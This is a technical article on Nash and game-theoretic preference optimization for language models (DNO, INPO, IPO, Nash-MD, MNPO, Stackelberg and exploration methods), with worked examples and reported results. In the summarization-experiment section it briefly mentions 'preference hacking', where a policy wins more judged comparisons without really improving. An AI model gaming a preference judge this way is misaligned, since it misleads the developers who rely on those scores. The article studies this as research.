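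If the win rates are exact, this solution doesn't depend on the source of the pairs, so a developer can include responses from a stronger model. When data are limited, the source still affects accuracy. Rosset and colleagues' error bound is useful only if the sampled pairs cover the responses that the old and new policies are likely to produce.

They also show that each exact update produces a policy that beats its predecessor. The new policy maximizes P(π ≻ πₜ) − KL(π ‖ πₜ)/η, and the old policy scores ½ on this objective, so

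P(πₜ₊₁ ≻ πₜ) ≥ ½ + KL(πₜ₊₁ ‖ πₜ)/η

But every policy can beat the one before it without the sequence approaching equilibrium. This happens in the A-B-C example when multiplicative weights circles the equilibrium.

### How DNO becomes DPO

The full DNO loss needs accurate win rates, which take a lot of computation to estimate, so Rosset and colleagues simplify it to use only a winner and a loser. If σ(D) were 1, the second term would vanish and the first would be −log σ(G/η), which is the DPO loss with πₜ as the reference policy and 1/η as the coefficient.

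Win rates lie between 0 and 1, so their difference D is at most 1 and the target probability σ(D) is at most 0.73. To allow higher targets, Rosset and colleagues multiply both D and G/η by a constant c, which leaves the solution G = ηD unchanged. The target probability becomes σ(cD). With D = 0.8, it is 0.69 at c = 1 and 0.98 at c = 5. With D = 0.1, it is only 0.62 even at c = 5. Their error bound gets worse as c grows, so they keep only pairs with a large margin, for which a moderate c is enough.

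Rounding the target from 0.98 up to 1 removes the limit on the update. With D = 0.8 and a target of 0.98, the loss is smallest at G = 0.8η and rises if the gap grows further. With a target of 1, a larger gap always reduces the loss, so only limited training or conflicting labels on other pairs keep the gap from growing.

Tsai and colleagues, who rebuilt the practical version of DNO, describe it as iterative on-policy DPO with a particular way of constructing pairs. They also note that a large gap between a judge's ratings doesn't necessarily mean a large gap in win rate. Raising the minimum rating gap from one point to five had little effect on their benchmark results, but they did not test whether rating gaps approximate win-rate gaps.

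### One comparison instead of two win rates

Iterative Nash policy optimization (INPO) gets the correct gap without estimating any win rates. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Iterative Nash Policy Optimization*, start from mirror descent on the regularized game, where the update starts from mₜ, the geometric mixture of πₜ and the reference policy μ that gives μ a weight of ητ. If g(y) = log [π(y)/mₜ(y)], the next policy must satisfy

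g(y) − g(y') = η [P(y ≻ πₜ) − P(y' ≻ πₜ)]

Computing the left-hand side doesn't require the normalizer of mₜ, because it cancels too.

INPO replaces the right-hand side with a fixed number. For each pair, the oracle picks a winner y₊ and a loser y₋, and the loss is

( g(y₊) − g(y₋) − η/2 )²

Every pair has the same target, whatever the win rates. If the responses are independent samples from πₜ, this loss still has the same minimizer as the exact squared loss, because the two differ only by a constant.

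To see this, write p(y) for P(y ≻ πₜ) and expand both squares. The squared gap is the same in both, because swapping the responses only changes its sign. The remaining terms that depend on the policy are

- exact loss: −2η E[(g(y) − g(y'))(p(y) − p(y'))] = −4η E[g(y)(p(y) − ½)]
- INPO loss: −η E[(g(y) − g(y'))(2P(y ≻ y') − 1)] = −4η E[g(y)(p(y) − ½)]

In the first line, p(y) averages ½ because πₜ wins half its comparisons with itself. In the second, averaging P(y ≻ y') over opponents y' from πₜ gives p(y). Both steps require the two responses to be sampled independently from πₜ.

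The experiments don't meet this condition. Zhang and colleagues sample eight responses to each prompt and run a knockout tournament among the winners and another among the losers. They train on the overall winner and loser if the winner also beats the loser directly. This takes only eleven comparisons, but the selected pair is no longer random, so the proof doesn't apply. They set η to 200 (0.005 in the paper, which uses the inverse) and ητ to one third. The target gap is therefore 100 for every pair.

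### Online IPO

INPO is closely related to an earlier loss. Identity preference optimization (IPO), which Azar and colleagues introduced in 2023, minimizes

( log [π(y₊)/μ(y₊)] − log [π(y₋)/μ(y₋)] − 1/(2τ) )²

This is the INPO loss with η = 1/τ, because mₜ is then equal to μ. If the pairs are independent samples from a fixed policy ρ, the same argument shows that the minimum is

π(y) = μ(y) exp(P(y ≻ ρ)/τ) / Z

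Offline IPO therefore finds the KL-regularized best reply to the policy that produced the data. The resulting policy is generally not an equilibrium.

In 2024, Calandriello and colleagues proposed online IPO, which samples both responses from the current policy at every step. For each gradient calculation, it treats the sampling distribution as fixed. The expected gradient of the loss is then

−(4/τ) E[ (P(y ≻ π) − ½ − τ log [π(y)/μ(y)]) ∇ log π(y) ]

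A gradient descent step on this loss is a self-play policy gradient step in the regularized game, up to a factor of 4/τ. This holds only if both responses are sampled from π. The second must come from π so that comparisons against it measure P(y ≻ π). The first must come from π so that ∇ log π(y) averages to zero, which removes a leftover term from the squared gap.

If the policy can set every response's probability separately, the gradient is zero only when P(y ≻ π) − τ log [π(y)/μ(y)] is the same for every response, which is the condition for the regularized equilibrium ν. Training isn't guaranteed to reach ν, and Zhang and colleagues say it is unclear how effectively the policy gradient method minimizes the objective.

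Calandriello and colleagues also proposed IPO-MD, which samples both responses from a mixture of the current policy and μ, similar to the opponent in Nash-MD. IPO-MD's resting point is therefore also the best reply to the mixture, not ν.

### The same pair under three losses

The A-B-C example shows how the targets differ. Suppose μ is the current policy, which gives each response probability 1/3, and η = 1. A's win rate is 0.567 and B's and C's are both 0.467, so the exact gap between A and B is 0.1. The table shows the gap that minimizes each loss, with DPO's coefficient set to 1.

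| Loss | One comparison, which A wins | A and B compared many times | Many random pairs from the policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPPO | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| INPO | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| DPO | No finite value | 1.39 | 0.41 |

With a single comparison, SPPO counts A's win as 1 and its tie with itself as ½, so A's estimated win rate is 0.75 and B's is 0.25. The targets are +0.25 and −0.25, and their gap of 0.5 equals INPO's fixed target of η/2. INPO's loss depends only on the difference, however, so values of −1.0 and −1.5 would fit equally well. If A and B are compared many times and B wins 20% of the comparisons, the average gap falls to 0.8 × 0.5 − 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.3 for both methods.

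The right answer appears only when C is included. Taken separately, the three pairs have average INPO targets of

- A over B: 0.3
- B over C: 0.2
- C over A: 0.1

No policy can satisfy all three, because gaps must add up to zero around a loop and these add up to 0.6. The squared loss spreads the error equally, taking 0.2 off each. This leaves 0.1, 0 and −0.1, which are exactly the differences in win rate that the multiplicative-weights update requires. INPO discards the cyclic part of the preferences in each round, but the problem is still a game because the win rates change as the policy changes.

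DPO does something similar with log-odds. With only A and B, its gap is log(0.8/0.2) = 1.39. With random pairs from the policy, the gap is 0.41, about four times the exact gap, as it is with a refreshed reward model.

With a coefficient of 0.1, the value Tsai and colleagues use, the gap is ten times as large. A single fully optimized round would then raise A's probability from 33% to 97%, and the next round would favor C, which beats A. Iterative DPO swung between single responses in this way in the COMAL simulations.

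### What remains of the game

Iterated DPO can have the equilibrium as a fixed point, even though its loss comes from the Bradley-Terry model. Suppose each round uses πₜ as the reference and trains on random pairs from πₜ, with labels that follow the oracle's probabilities. DPO leaves the policy unchanged only if the fitted scores are all equal, which requires every response to win exactly half its comparisons with responses drawn from the policy. A policy that meets this condition and gives every response some probability is an equilibrium of the original game. As with multiplicative weights, the policy may cycle around this equilibrium without converging to it.

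If the reference stays fixed at μ instead, online DPO settles near the regularized equilibrium, provided the win rates are close together. A small error remains because Bradley-Terry scores are not exactly proportional to win rates, but online IPO doesn't have this error.

How the developer selects and labels pairs can matter more than which loss they use. Suppose the policy in the A-B-C example has reached equilibrium, producing A with probability 1/3, B with 1/6 and C with 1/2. The table shows how often A would appear as the winner or the loser of a training pair.

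| Pairs and labels | A is the winner | A is the loser |
|---|---|---|
| Two random responses, label drawn with the oracle's probability | 22.2% | 22.2% |
| Two random responses, label always the more likely winner | 11.1% | 33.3% |
| Best and worst of three responses, by average win rate in the group | 25.0% | 41.7% |

In the first row, A's wins and losses balance, so the policy doesn't change. In the other two rows, DPO and INPO would both make A less likely and move the policy away from equilibrium.

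The second row describes a judge that always gives the same verdict on a pair, such as a language model at temperature zero. Its verdicts turn preferences of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6 into 1, so training targets the equilibrium of a different game, which gives each response probability 1/3. A policy that always answers A would beat that mixture 56.7% of the time under the original preferences. If there is a Condorcet winner, it remains one under these verdicts, so the equilibrium does not change.

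The problem in the third row is that a narrow win counts as much as a large one. SPPO is less sensitive to this because its targets depend on the estimated win rates. With the same groups of three, its upward and downward pushes on each response nearly cancel at equilibrium. The large η used in practice scales all the pushes equally, so it doesn't upset this balance at the start of a round, but it makes overshooting easier.

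The practical version of DNO is further from the game. In the version Tsai and colleagues tested, a judge rates five responses from the policy and one from a stronger model on a scale from 0 to 6. Each training pair combines a response rated at least 5 with one rated at least two points lower, or one point lower when the policy's response beats the stronger model's. The judge sees all six responses together, so the others may influence each rating. Apart from that, a response's rating doesn't depend on what the current policy produces, and the policy has no opponent to respond to. Repeated rounds of DPO then push the policy toward responses with high ratings, as reward-based training does.

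## Choosing the opponent

A comparison shows only whether one response is better than another, so a response's reward depends on the policy that produces the other response. If this opponent policy is π', the reward for a response y to a prompt x is P(y ≻ π' | x). In the A-B-C example, A beats B with probability 0.8, B beats C with 0.7 and C beats A with 0.6. Against an opponent that always answers B, the reward is 0.8 for A and 0.3 for C. Against one that always answers A, it is 0.5 for A and 0.6 for C.

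### Fixed, moving and slow opponents

The simplest opponent is the frozen reference policy μ. Training becomes ordinary reinforcement learning with a fixed reward, and the developer can generate μ's responses once and reuse them. The policy is then trained toward the best reply to μ, but other policies may beat that reply. With a uniform μ and τ = 0.1, the best reply in the example answers A 58% of the time. Its exploitability is 0.042, about twice that of the regularized equilibrium ν, the policy that is its own best reply under the KL penalty. A fixed opponent also provides less training signal as the policy improves, because once the policy wins 98% of its comparisons, nearly every response gets the same reward.

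Using the current policy as its own opponent keeps the match even and requires no extra samples, because each response in a pair can serve as the other's opponent. But without a KL penalty, the policy may cycle around the equilibrium indefinitely.

Other opponents change more slowly. In fictitious play, a method from 1951, each new policy is the best reply to a uniform mixture of all earlier ones. The mixture converges to an equilibrium in constant-sum games, but the developer has to store every policy in it. A moving average of the model's weights can serve as the opponent instead. It requires storing only one extra copy of the model, but it only approximates a mixture of the past policies. After each step, the opponent's weights become w times their old value plus 1 − w times the current policy's weights. With w = 0.999, the average covers roughly the last 1,000 steps.

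In Nash-MD, the opponent is a geometric mixture of the current policy and μ, with weight w on μ. Setting w = 0 gives self-play, and setting w = 1 makes μ the opponent. In the example, w = 0.25 would move the resting point slightly away from ν but would not increase its exploitability, which would be 0.021.

The table compares these opponents in the game with a KL penalty, except for fictitious play, which it describes in the original game. "Extra memory" means memory beyond that used by the policy and μ, which the penalty already requires.

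| Opponent | Extra memory | Where training can settle | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | None | Best reply to μ | Other policies may beat the result |
| Current policy | None | ν | May circle if the penalty is weak |
| Geometric mixture | None | Best reply to the mixture | Two models must run for every token |
| Moving average of weights | One model | ν | No convergence guarantee |
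| All past policies (fictitious play) | One model per policy | Equilibrium, for the average policy | Storage |

### Sampling from a geometric mixture

Sampling exactly from a geometric mixture of two language models is infeasible, because it requires normalizing π(y)^(1 − w) μ(y)^w over all possible responses.

Munos and colleagues therefore mix the two models one token at a time. At each position, both models compute their logits (unnormalized log-probabilities) for the next token. The algorithm averages the logits with weights 1 − w and w, converts the result into probabilities, and draws the next token from them. Both models then continue from the same text.

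The result differs from the true mixture because the probabilities are rescaled at every token instead of once per response. Suppose both models begin a response with "Yes" or "No" with equal probability. After "Yes", both always give the same continuation. After "No", there are two possible continuations. One model gives them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and the other gives them 0.1 and 0.9. With w = ½, the unscaled probability is 0.5 for the "Yes" response and √(0.45 × 0.05) = 0.15 for each "No" response. Rescaling these once, over whole responses, gives "Yes" a probability of 62.5%. Token-by-token sampling begins with "Yes" 50% of the time, because the first token's probabilities don't reflect the models' disagreement after "No". Munos and colleagues leave the size of this difference in real models to future work.

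### The summarization experiment

Munos and colleagues compared these opponents on TL;DR, a dataset of Reddit posts and summaries. They trained a 3-billion-parameter preference model on 92,820 human comparisons. It agreed with people on about 78% of high-confidence test comparisons, compared with 76% for a reward model of the same size. The policies were smaller T5 models, all started from the same supervised model, μ, and trained for 10,000 steps. The game-based runs used τ = 0.008, and an RLHF baseline used the reward model with τ = 0.05.

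A much larger model, PaLM 2 Large, then judged 2,000 pairs of summaries for each pair of policies. The table gives win rates in percent, with a 95% margin of error of at most 2.3 points.

| Opponent during training | Against the starting model | Against RLHF | Against self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixture, w = 0 (self-play) | 98.3 | 48.9 | – |
| Mixture, w = 0.125 | 98.2 | 59.8 | 59.2 |
| Mixture, w = 0.25 | 98.9 | 51.9 | 50.4 |
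| Mixture, w = 0.375 | 98.7 | 56.1 | 54.5 |
| Mixture, w = 0.5 | 98.5 | 50.1 | 49.9 |
| Mixture, w = 0.625 | 98.2 | 43.6 | 45.1 |
| Mixture, w = 0.75 | 96.5 | 28.4 | 31.0 |
| Mixture, w = 1 (starting model) | 94.3 | 14.8 | 21.1 |
| Moving average, w = 0.999, last policy | 97.0 | 46.8 | 44.5 |
| Moving average, w = 0.999, averaged weights | 97.7 | 47.7 | 46.4 |
| Moving average, w = 0.9995, last policy | 96.1 | 32.0 | 36.2 |
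| Moving average, w = 0.9995, averaged weights | 98.0 | 51.0 | 48.8 |

Mixture weights from 0.125 to 0.375 did best. The policy trained with w = 0.125 beat all 13 others, including the starting model and RLHF, so it was a Condorcet winner among them. But performance doesn't vary smoothly with w. The policy trained with w = 0.25 did worse than those at either neighboring weight and statistically tied with self-play. Some of these gaps may come from differences between training runs, since the margin of error covers only the sampling of comparisons.

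The moving averages did no better than self-play. Munos and colleagues suggest that averaging weights may approximate averaging policies poorly. Even so, with w = 0.9995, the model with averaged weights beat the last policy from the same run 66% of the time.

The policy trained only against the starting model did worst, even at beating the starting model. Munos and colleagues suspect preference hacking, in which a policy wins more comparisons under the preference oracle without really improving, but their other results make it more likely that the fixed opponent became too easy and left little to learn from. Under the training preference model, with the KL penalties included, this policy scored 0.933 against the starting model, while every other trained policy scored at least 0.965. It was trained to maximize exactly that score, so it had not found the best reply to the starting model.

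The choice of judge mattered at least as much as the choice of opponent. Self-play scored 0.741 against RLHF under the training preference model with penalties, but PaLM 2 preferred self-play's summaries to RLHF's only 48.9% of the time.

The best weight may not carry over to other models either. *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (Pásztor, Kleine Buening and Krause, 2026) tried five weights from 0 to 1 when training Qwen2.5-0.5B with Nash-MD's policy gradient, and chose 0.75 based on win rate over the starting model. The better policies in the summarization experiment scored almost the same on this measure.

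### Separating the opponent from the penalty

Nash-MD uses the mixture both as the opponent and as the policy that each update stays close to, which builds in the KL penalty toward μ. This works only for reverse KL, KL(π ‖ μ), so a different penalty requires another method.

*RSPO* (2025) uses the current policy as the opponent and adds the penalty as a separate term to the loss of SPPO, the self-play regression method. The penalty can be reverse KL, forward KL (KL(μ ‖ π), which is large when the policy gives too little probability to responses that μ produces), a chi-squared divergence, or a combination. If the penalty satisfies a convexity condition, the last policy provably converges to the equilibrium of the game with that penalty.

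The main test trained Mistral-7B-Instruct for three rounds, with PairRM as the preference oracle. The scores are length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0.

| Penalty | Win rate (%) |
|---|---|
| None (SPPO) | 28.5 |
| Chi-squared | 30.0 |
| Reverse KL | 34.2 |
| Forward and reverse KL | 35.4 |

Longer training did not close the gap. The best of nine rounds of SPPO reached 29.2%. The gain was smaller with other models, from 38.8% to 43.7% with a Llama 8B model and from 50.5% to 51.8% with Gemma-2-2B. The comparison favors the penalized versions somewhat, because the researchers tuned the penalties but ran SPPO with its default settings.

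Stronger forward KL made Mistral's responses shorter but lowered their raw win rate, possibly because forward KL violates the convexity condition. Stronger reverse KL made the responses longer. Combining the two was meant to keep the higher win rate without the extra length.

### Several opponents at once

A policy trained against one opponent may lose its ability to beat others. *Multiplayer Nash Preference Optimization* (Wu, Huang and colleagues, 2025; published at ICLR 2026) therefore proposes a game with many players (MNPO), in which each policy is trained to beat all the others on average.

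In theory, using several opponents adds less than it seems to, because a policy's average win rate against them equals its win rate against a single opponent that picks one of them at random for each comparison. If all players also start from the same policy and share a preference oracle, they stay identical throughout training, for the same reason that self-play needs only one copy of the policy. The update then reduces to ordinary multiplicative weights.

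The practical version brings in older checkpoints, but they don't generate any responses. Both responses in a pair come from the current policy. The checkpoints enter only through the loss, which compares a target with

log [π(y₊)/π(y₋)] − Σⱼ λⱼ log [πₜ₋ⱼ(y₊)/πₜ₋ⱼ(y₋)]

where y₊ is the winner, y₋ is the loser and λⱼ is the weight of the checkpoint from j rounds ago. The checkpoints are therefore not opponents in the sense used here, but anchors that limit how far the policy moves. This also keeps memory costs low, because the developer can compute each checkpoint's probabilities once per round and then unload it. INPO, which anchors the policy to the current checkpoint and μ, is a special case.

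Starting from Gemma-2-9B-it, MNPO reached 57.3% on AlpacaEval 2.0 with GPT-5-mini as judge, compared with 56.1% for INPO and 54.4% for DPO. Its lead over INPO was larger on Arena-Hard, where it scored 52.3% and INPO scored 48.0%. Counting the policy as a player, the AlpacaEval score was 53.3% with one player, 54.3% with two, 57.3% with three and 57.4% with four. Some of the lead over INPO may come from tuning, since the team searched over the checkpoints' weights. The feedback came from a reward model that scores each response separately, so the experiment can't show that more players help with cyclic preferences.

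Another version trains three policies, each with its own reward model, and anchors each policy to the others. The policies scored between 56.0% and 59.6% on AlpacaEval. Because the reward models can give different winners for the same comparison, the game isn't constant-sum and the convergence guarantee doesn't apply.

### An opponent that answers second

In the games so far, neither player sees the other's response before answering. Pásztor and colleagues let one player go second, as in the economist Heinrich von Stackelberg's model of competition between a leading firm and a follower. The Leader π gives a response y, and the Follower ω sees it and tries to beat it:

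max over π of min over ω of E[P(y ≻ y' | x)], with y from π(· | x) and y' from ω(· | x, y)

Randomizing no longer protects the Leader, because the Follower sees which response the Leader drew. Without KL penalties, the Leader therefore gives the response with the highest worst-case win rate. In the A-B-C example, A wins at least 40% of the time, C at least 30% and B at least 20%, so the Leader answers A and the Follower answers C. The Leader's answer is consistent but, unlike the equilibrium mixture, exploitable. If there is a Condorcet winner, both players choose it.

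The Follower is also useful after training, because it can revise an answer that a user rejects. Suppose three equally large groups of users have the rankings A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B. The Nash policy picks an answer at random, so the chance that a given user's favorite appears is 56% in two independent tries and 70% in three. If the Leader starts at random and the Follower then revises each answer, the chance is 67% in two tries and 100% in three, because the Follower moves through the cycle without repeating an answer.

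A single language model can play both Leader and Follower. As the Follower, it receives the prompt, the Leader's answer and an instruction to improve that answer. In the test on Qwen2.5-0.5B, answers were compared using a preference model trained on human ratings. The Leader's answers beat Nash-MD's 50.3% of the time. The Follower's revisions beat Nash-MD's answers 59.4% of the time and the Leader's answers 60.5% of the time.

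Having a second attempt doesn't by itself explain the Follower's results. When Nash-MD revised its own answers, the revisions won only 49.3% of comparisons with the originals. When a model trained with RLOO, a reward-based method, did the same, its revisions won 40.3%. The trained Follower also improved other models' answers, and its revisions of Nash-MD's answers won 60.0% of the time.

A larger test began with an 8-billion-parameter Tulu 3 model and used a 70-billion-parameter judge for feedback. IFEval measures how often a model follows instructions that a program can check, such as a word limit.

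| Model | AlpacaEval 2.0, length-controlled win rate (%) | IFEval accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 8.8 | 67.5 |
| Leader | 35.0 | 71.7 |
| Follower | 44.6 | 61.9 |
| Tulu 3 trained with DPO | 33.4 | 75.2 |

The Follower's revisions scored higher with the AlpacaEval judge but broke explicit instructions more often. The starting model already did worse on IFEval when asked to revise its answers, scoring 59.9%. Pásztor and colleagues suggest the longer context may be the cause, and propose adding a reward for following instructions that a program can check.

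### Responses that self-play never tries

In self-play, the current policy learns only about responses it is likely to produce. If an excellent response has a probability of one in a billion, training will probably never sample it, so the policy won't learn that this response beats its usual ones.

A response that μ almost never produces could be one of the most common at equilibrium. The equilibrium condition for ν allows the ratio of two responses' probabilities to differ from its value under μ by a factor of up to e^(1/τ), which is about 22,000 at τ = 0.1 and 10⁴³ at τ = 0.01.

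Nan, Li and colleagues (2026) use this to derive a lower bound for INPO in *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization*. They construct a game in which the number of samples needed to approach equilibrium grows at least as fast as e^(1/(4τ)). At τ = 0.01, there is still at least a 50% chance after nine billion samples that every policy produced has been far from equilibrium.

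The problem remains with a fixed dataset. *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model* (Ye, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) analyzes a cautious offline method that considers every preference function consistent with the data and chooses the policy that does best in the worst case. With N comparisons, the policy's worst-case payoff in the regularized game falls short of one half by at most an amount proportional to √(C/N). C is large when the data provide little information about how the equilibrium policy would do against some opponent.

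For long responses, C is probably enormous. Ye and colleagues measured an average KL divergence of 456 between two Gemma models of different sizes, which means a typical response from one can be around e⁴⁵⁶ times less likely under the other. Data from one model may therefore provide almost no information about the other's responses.

They also propose an online method with two roles. The main agent plays the equilibrium strategy under the current estimate of the preference function, while its opponent, the "enhancer", is chosen to produce comparisons whose results are still uncertain. Total regret grows only as √T and has no exponential dependence on 1/τ. But the method requires an explicit preference model and a routine that solves the whole game in every round, which is impractical for language models.

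Exploratory Nash preference optimization (ENPO), the method of Nan and colleagues, removes both requirements. Each round has three steps:

1. Collect pairs in which one response comes from an earlier policy and the other from an explorer policy, and estimate how often each response beats the current policy.
2. Fit the next policy to the resulting differences in win rate, with an extra term that keeps it likely to produce its own recent responses.
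3. Choose a new explorer whose responses would best distinguish the policy from some alternative that the data have not yet ruled out.

The third step maximizes the ratio of the squared disagreement between the policy and the alternative on the explorer's responses to their disagreement on the pairs collected so far. It therefore favors responses about which the data provide little information.

Regret again grows roughly with √T, without the exponential factor. The guarantee is still far from practical because the number of comparisons in round t grows with t³, reaching about a million in round 100. The explorer finds gaps in what the policy has learned from the oracle, but finding errors in the oracle itself requires a different game.

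For language models, Nan and colleagues replace the search for an explorer with DENPO, an approximation that takes less compute. They tested it on Llama-3-8B-Instruct over three rounds of 20,000 prompts. The table shows length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0, averaged over three runs, with GPT-4 Turbo as judge. The starting model scored 28.6%.

| Step size η | INPO (%) | DENPO (%) |
|---|---|---|
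| 133 | 45.8 | 44.3 |
| 267 | 44.2 | 45.5 |
| 533 | 39.6 | 47.5 |
| 1,067 | 26.8 | 47.9 |

At the smallest step size, exploration made no clear difference. DENPO's advantage is that it works with much larger steps, though its best setting beats INPO's best by only 2.1 points. Because DENPO adds both an explorer and a stabilizing term, this comparison doesn't show which one produces the advantage. INPO also improved substantially with τ = 0.0025, where the lower bound is extremely large, so a policy can evidently get much better without coming close to equilibrium.

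## Mixed strategies and the variety of outputs

For some preferences, game-based training keeps a model's answers varied, as its supporters often claim, because an equilibrium can mix several responses where reward-based training would settle on one. It does not do this when preferences are simply split between two answers.

A language model can already play a mixed strategy, because it samples each token from a probability distribution. But developers often change the amount of randomness after training by dividing the logits by a temperature T, which raises each token's probability to the power 1/T before rescaling. At T = 1 the policy is unchanged, and as T approaches zero the model approaches always picking the most likely token.

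Sampling at a lower temperature can move the policy away from the equilibrium. In the A-B-C example, the equilibrium policy answers A with probability 1/3, B with 1/6 and C with 1/2. If each response is a single token, then at T = 0.5 the policy answers C 64% of the time, and an opponent that always answers B wins 54% of comparisons. At T = 0 the policy always answers C, and the same opponent wins 70%.

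### Three types of people

Munos and colleagues argue for the equilibrium with a population of three types. Each type has one firm preference and chooses at random on the other two pairs:

| Type | Share of the population | Firm preference |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/3 − ε | y₂ over y₁ |
| 2 | 1/3 + ε/2 | y₁ over y₃ |
| 3 | 1/3 + ε/2 | y₃ over y₂ |

The combined preferences form a cycle. y₂ beats y₁ with probability 2/3 − ε/2, while y₁ beats y₃ and y₃ beats y₂ with probability 2/3 + ε/4 each.

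Bradley-Terry scores fitted to evenly sampled pairs rank the responses by their average win rates, which are ½ + 3ε/8 for y₁, ½ − 3ε/8 for y₂ and ½ for y₃. A policy that maximizes the score therefore always answers y₁ if ε is slightly positive and y₂ if ε is slightly negative. The equilibrium gives y₁ and y₂ with probability 1/3 + ε/2 each and y₃ with probability 1/3 − ε, so when ε goes from −0.01 to 0.01, y₁'s share rises only from 32.8% to 33.8%.

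A KL penalty also smooths the reward solution. With a uniform reference policy, τ = 0.1 and ε = 0.01, the solution outputs y₁ 37% of the time, y₃ 33% and y₂ 30%.

### When the equilibrium mixes

The smooth behavior in this example depends on the cycle. If there is a Condorcet winner, the only equilibrium is to always give that response. Liu and colleagues prove that, without ties or a KL penalty, an equilibrium can consist of a single response only if that response is a Condorcet winner.

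A slim majority is therefore enough for one response to get all the probability. If 51% of people prefer one answer and 49% prefer the other, the equilibrium always gives the first. If two percent of people switch to the second, the equilibrium always gives that one instead, just as the reward solution would. A mixed equilibrium needs at least three responses, because with only two, always giving the one more people prefer would beat the mixture.

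The jump can also happen with more responses. In an example from Liu and colleagues, a fourth response, y₄, narrowly beats every member of a cycle, so the equilibrium is to always answer y₄. If y₄'s win rate against one member, y₃, fell from 51% to 49%, the equilibrium would be to answer y₃ half the time, and y₄ and another member, y₂, a quarter of the time each.

Even a mixed equilibrium can leave out a response that many people like. Liu and colleagues construct an example with four responses in a cycle. The equilibrium gives three of them equally often and never gives the fourth, although two thirds of people prefer the fourth to one of the three.

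Liu and colleagues are nevertheless optimistic about minority preferences, because Condorcet winners become rare in their random-ranking models as the number of responses grows. Condorcet winners seem to be more common among real responses. In *Inference-Time Nash Alignment*, Hosseini, Mandal and Zhang (2026) drew sets of 64 responses from a language model and compared every pair with a preference model. In 73.8% of the sets, the response with the best average win rate also beat every other response, so the equilibrium was a single response. If three labelers ranked the responses at random, only about 30% of such sets would have a Condorcet winner, and the share would be lower with more labelers.

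### Variety from the KL penalty

A KL penalty keeps some variety even without a cycle. Suppose there are two responses, the oracle prefers the first with probability ½ + m, and the reference policy μ gives them equal probability. The equilibrium condition from the regularized game then reduces to

ν(first)/ν(second) = exp(m/τ)

Reward-based training gives a similar formula, with the log-odds of the preference in place of m. For a 51–49 split, m is 0.01 and the log-odds are 0.04. The table shows how often each method gives the majority's answer.

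| τ | Regularized game (%) | Reward-based training (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.2 | 51.0 |
| 0.1 | 52.5 | 59.9 |
| 0.01 | 73.1 | 98.2 |
| 0 | 100 | 100 |

At the same τ, the game keeps more variety only because its payoffs are on a smaller scale. Multiplying τ by four in reward-based training removes the difference. With the settings from the summarization experiment by Munos and colleagues (τ = 0.008 for the game and 0.05 for RLHF), the game would give the majority's answer 78% of the time here, and RLHF would give it 69% of the time.

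The variety that comes from regularization also depends partly on μ. If μ gives the first response 90% of the time, the regularized equilibrium at τ = 0.1 gives it 91% of the time, even though people are almost evenly divided between the two responses. As τ goes to zero, only the variety that comes from cycles remains. Changing the sampling temperature can add or remove variety from either source, but it adds no information about preferences. With two responses, uniform μ and single-token answers, halving the temperature has the same effect as halving τ.

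### Changing the payoff

The game might represent a 51–49 split better with a different payoff. In *Fundamental Limits of Game-Theoretic LLM Alignment*, Shi, Liu and colleagues (2025) replace P(y ≻ y') with Ψ(P(y ≻ y')), where Ψ can be any function, and ask what the equilibrium then guarantees.

One possible guarantee concerns the Smith set, which is the smallest nonempty set of responses whose members all beat every response outside it. With a Condorcet winner, the Smith set contains only that response. In the A-B-C example, it contains all three. A method is Smith consistent if its equilibria use only responses in the Smith set. Shi and colleagues prove that, if there are no ties and Ψ is continuous at ½, this holds exactly when

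Ψ(t) + Ψ(1 − t) = 2Ψ(½) for every t, and Ψ(t) < Ψ(½) for t < ½

The first condition makes the game symmetric, and the second makes losing a comparison worse than tying. To see why they are enough, suppose a policy sometimes gives responses from outside the Smith set. An opponent can copy the policy but leave those responses out. By symmetry, the opponent ties on average with the part it copied, and it beats the responses it left out. If the policy never gives responses from the Smith set, any member of the set beats it.

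The ordinary payoff, Ψ(t) = t, meets both conditions. So does the log-odds payoff, Ψ(t) = log [t/(1 − t)], which extends the reward-based objective to preferences that have no scores. A payoff that counts only which response has the majority is also Smith consistent, although it is not continuous at ½. The same responses are acceptable under all three payoffs, but how often each response is given differs. In the A-B-C example, the ordinary payoff gives shares of 33%, 17% and 50%, the log-odds payoff gives 32%, 15% and 53%, and the majority payoff gives a third each.

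Smith consistency can hold even if the preference model is not very accurate, as long as its distortions meet the two conditions. But the first condition requires antisymmetry, and Shi and colleagues point out that several preference models in use don't guarantee it. Correcting for position bias therefore matters here too.

Preference matching is a much stronger requirement. If Bradley-Terry scores exist, a policy matches preferences when it gives each response with probability proportional to exp r(x, y), so if preferences between two responses split 51–49, the policy gives the first one 51% of the time. Neither the ordinary payoff nor log-odds can produce this policy without a penalty, because the response with the highest score is a Condorcet winner and gets all the probability.

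Shi and colleagues prove that no other smooth Ψ can do it either. Let π⋆ be the policy to be matched and n the number of possible responses. They assume that the payoff for two different responses depends only on the ratio of their probabilities under π⋆, which is all that can be learned from comparisons under Bradley-Terry, and that the payoff for two identical responses is a constant that doesn't depend on n. For π⋆ to be the only equilibrium, it must earn the same expected payoff against every opposing response. If the first player gives y and the second gives y', the only smooth payoff for different responses that can achieve this is a multiple of π⋆(y')/π⋆(y), up to an additive constant. But it works only if the payoff for identical responses depends on n, which violates the second assumption. For example, the first player could receive −π⋆(y')/π⋆(y) when the responses differ and n −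 1 when they are the same. Training on this payoff would be infeasible with 10⁵⁰⁰ possible responses.

The theorem does not cover games with a KL penalty. With log-odds payoffs, a uniform reference policy and τ = 1, the regularized equilibrium matches Bradley-Terry preferences exactly, as reward-based training does in the first row of the table above. But a uniform policy over all possible text would produce almost nothing but gibberish. With a realistic reference policy μ, the equilibrium is μ reweighted by exp r.

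### Several responses per prompt

Cai and Zheng (2026), in *Asymptotic Universal Alignment*, instead have the model give k responses to a prompt. The user picks a favorite, which should hold up against any single response from a rival. They prove that the best win rate any method can guarantee in general is k/(k + 1), which is 67% with two responses and 90% with nine.

Sampling repeatedly from the Nash policy can fall far short of this. When 51% of people prefer one answer, the Nash policy gives that answer all k times, so the other 49% never see the one they want. The guaranteed win rate stays near one half however large k is.

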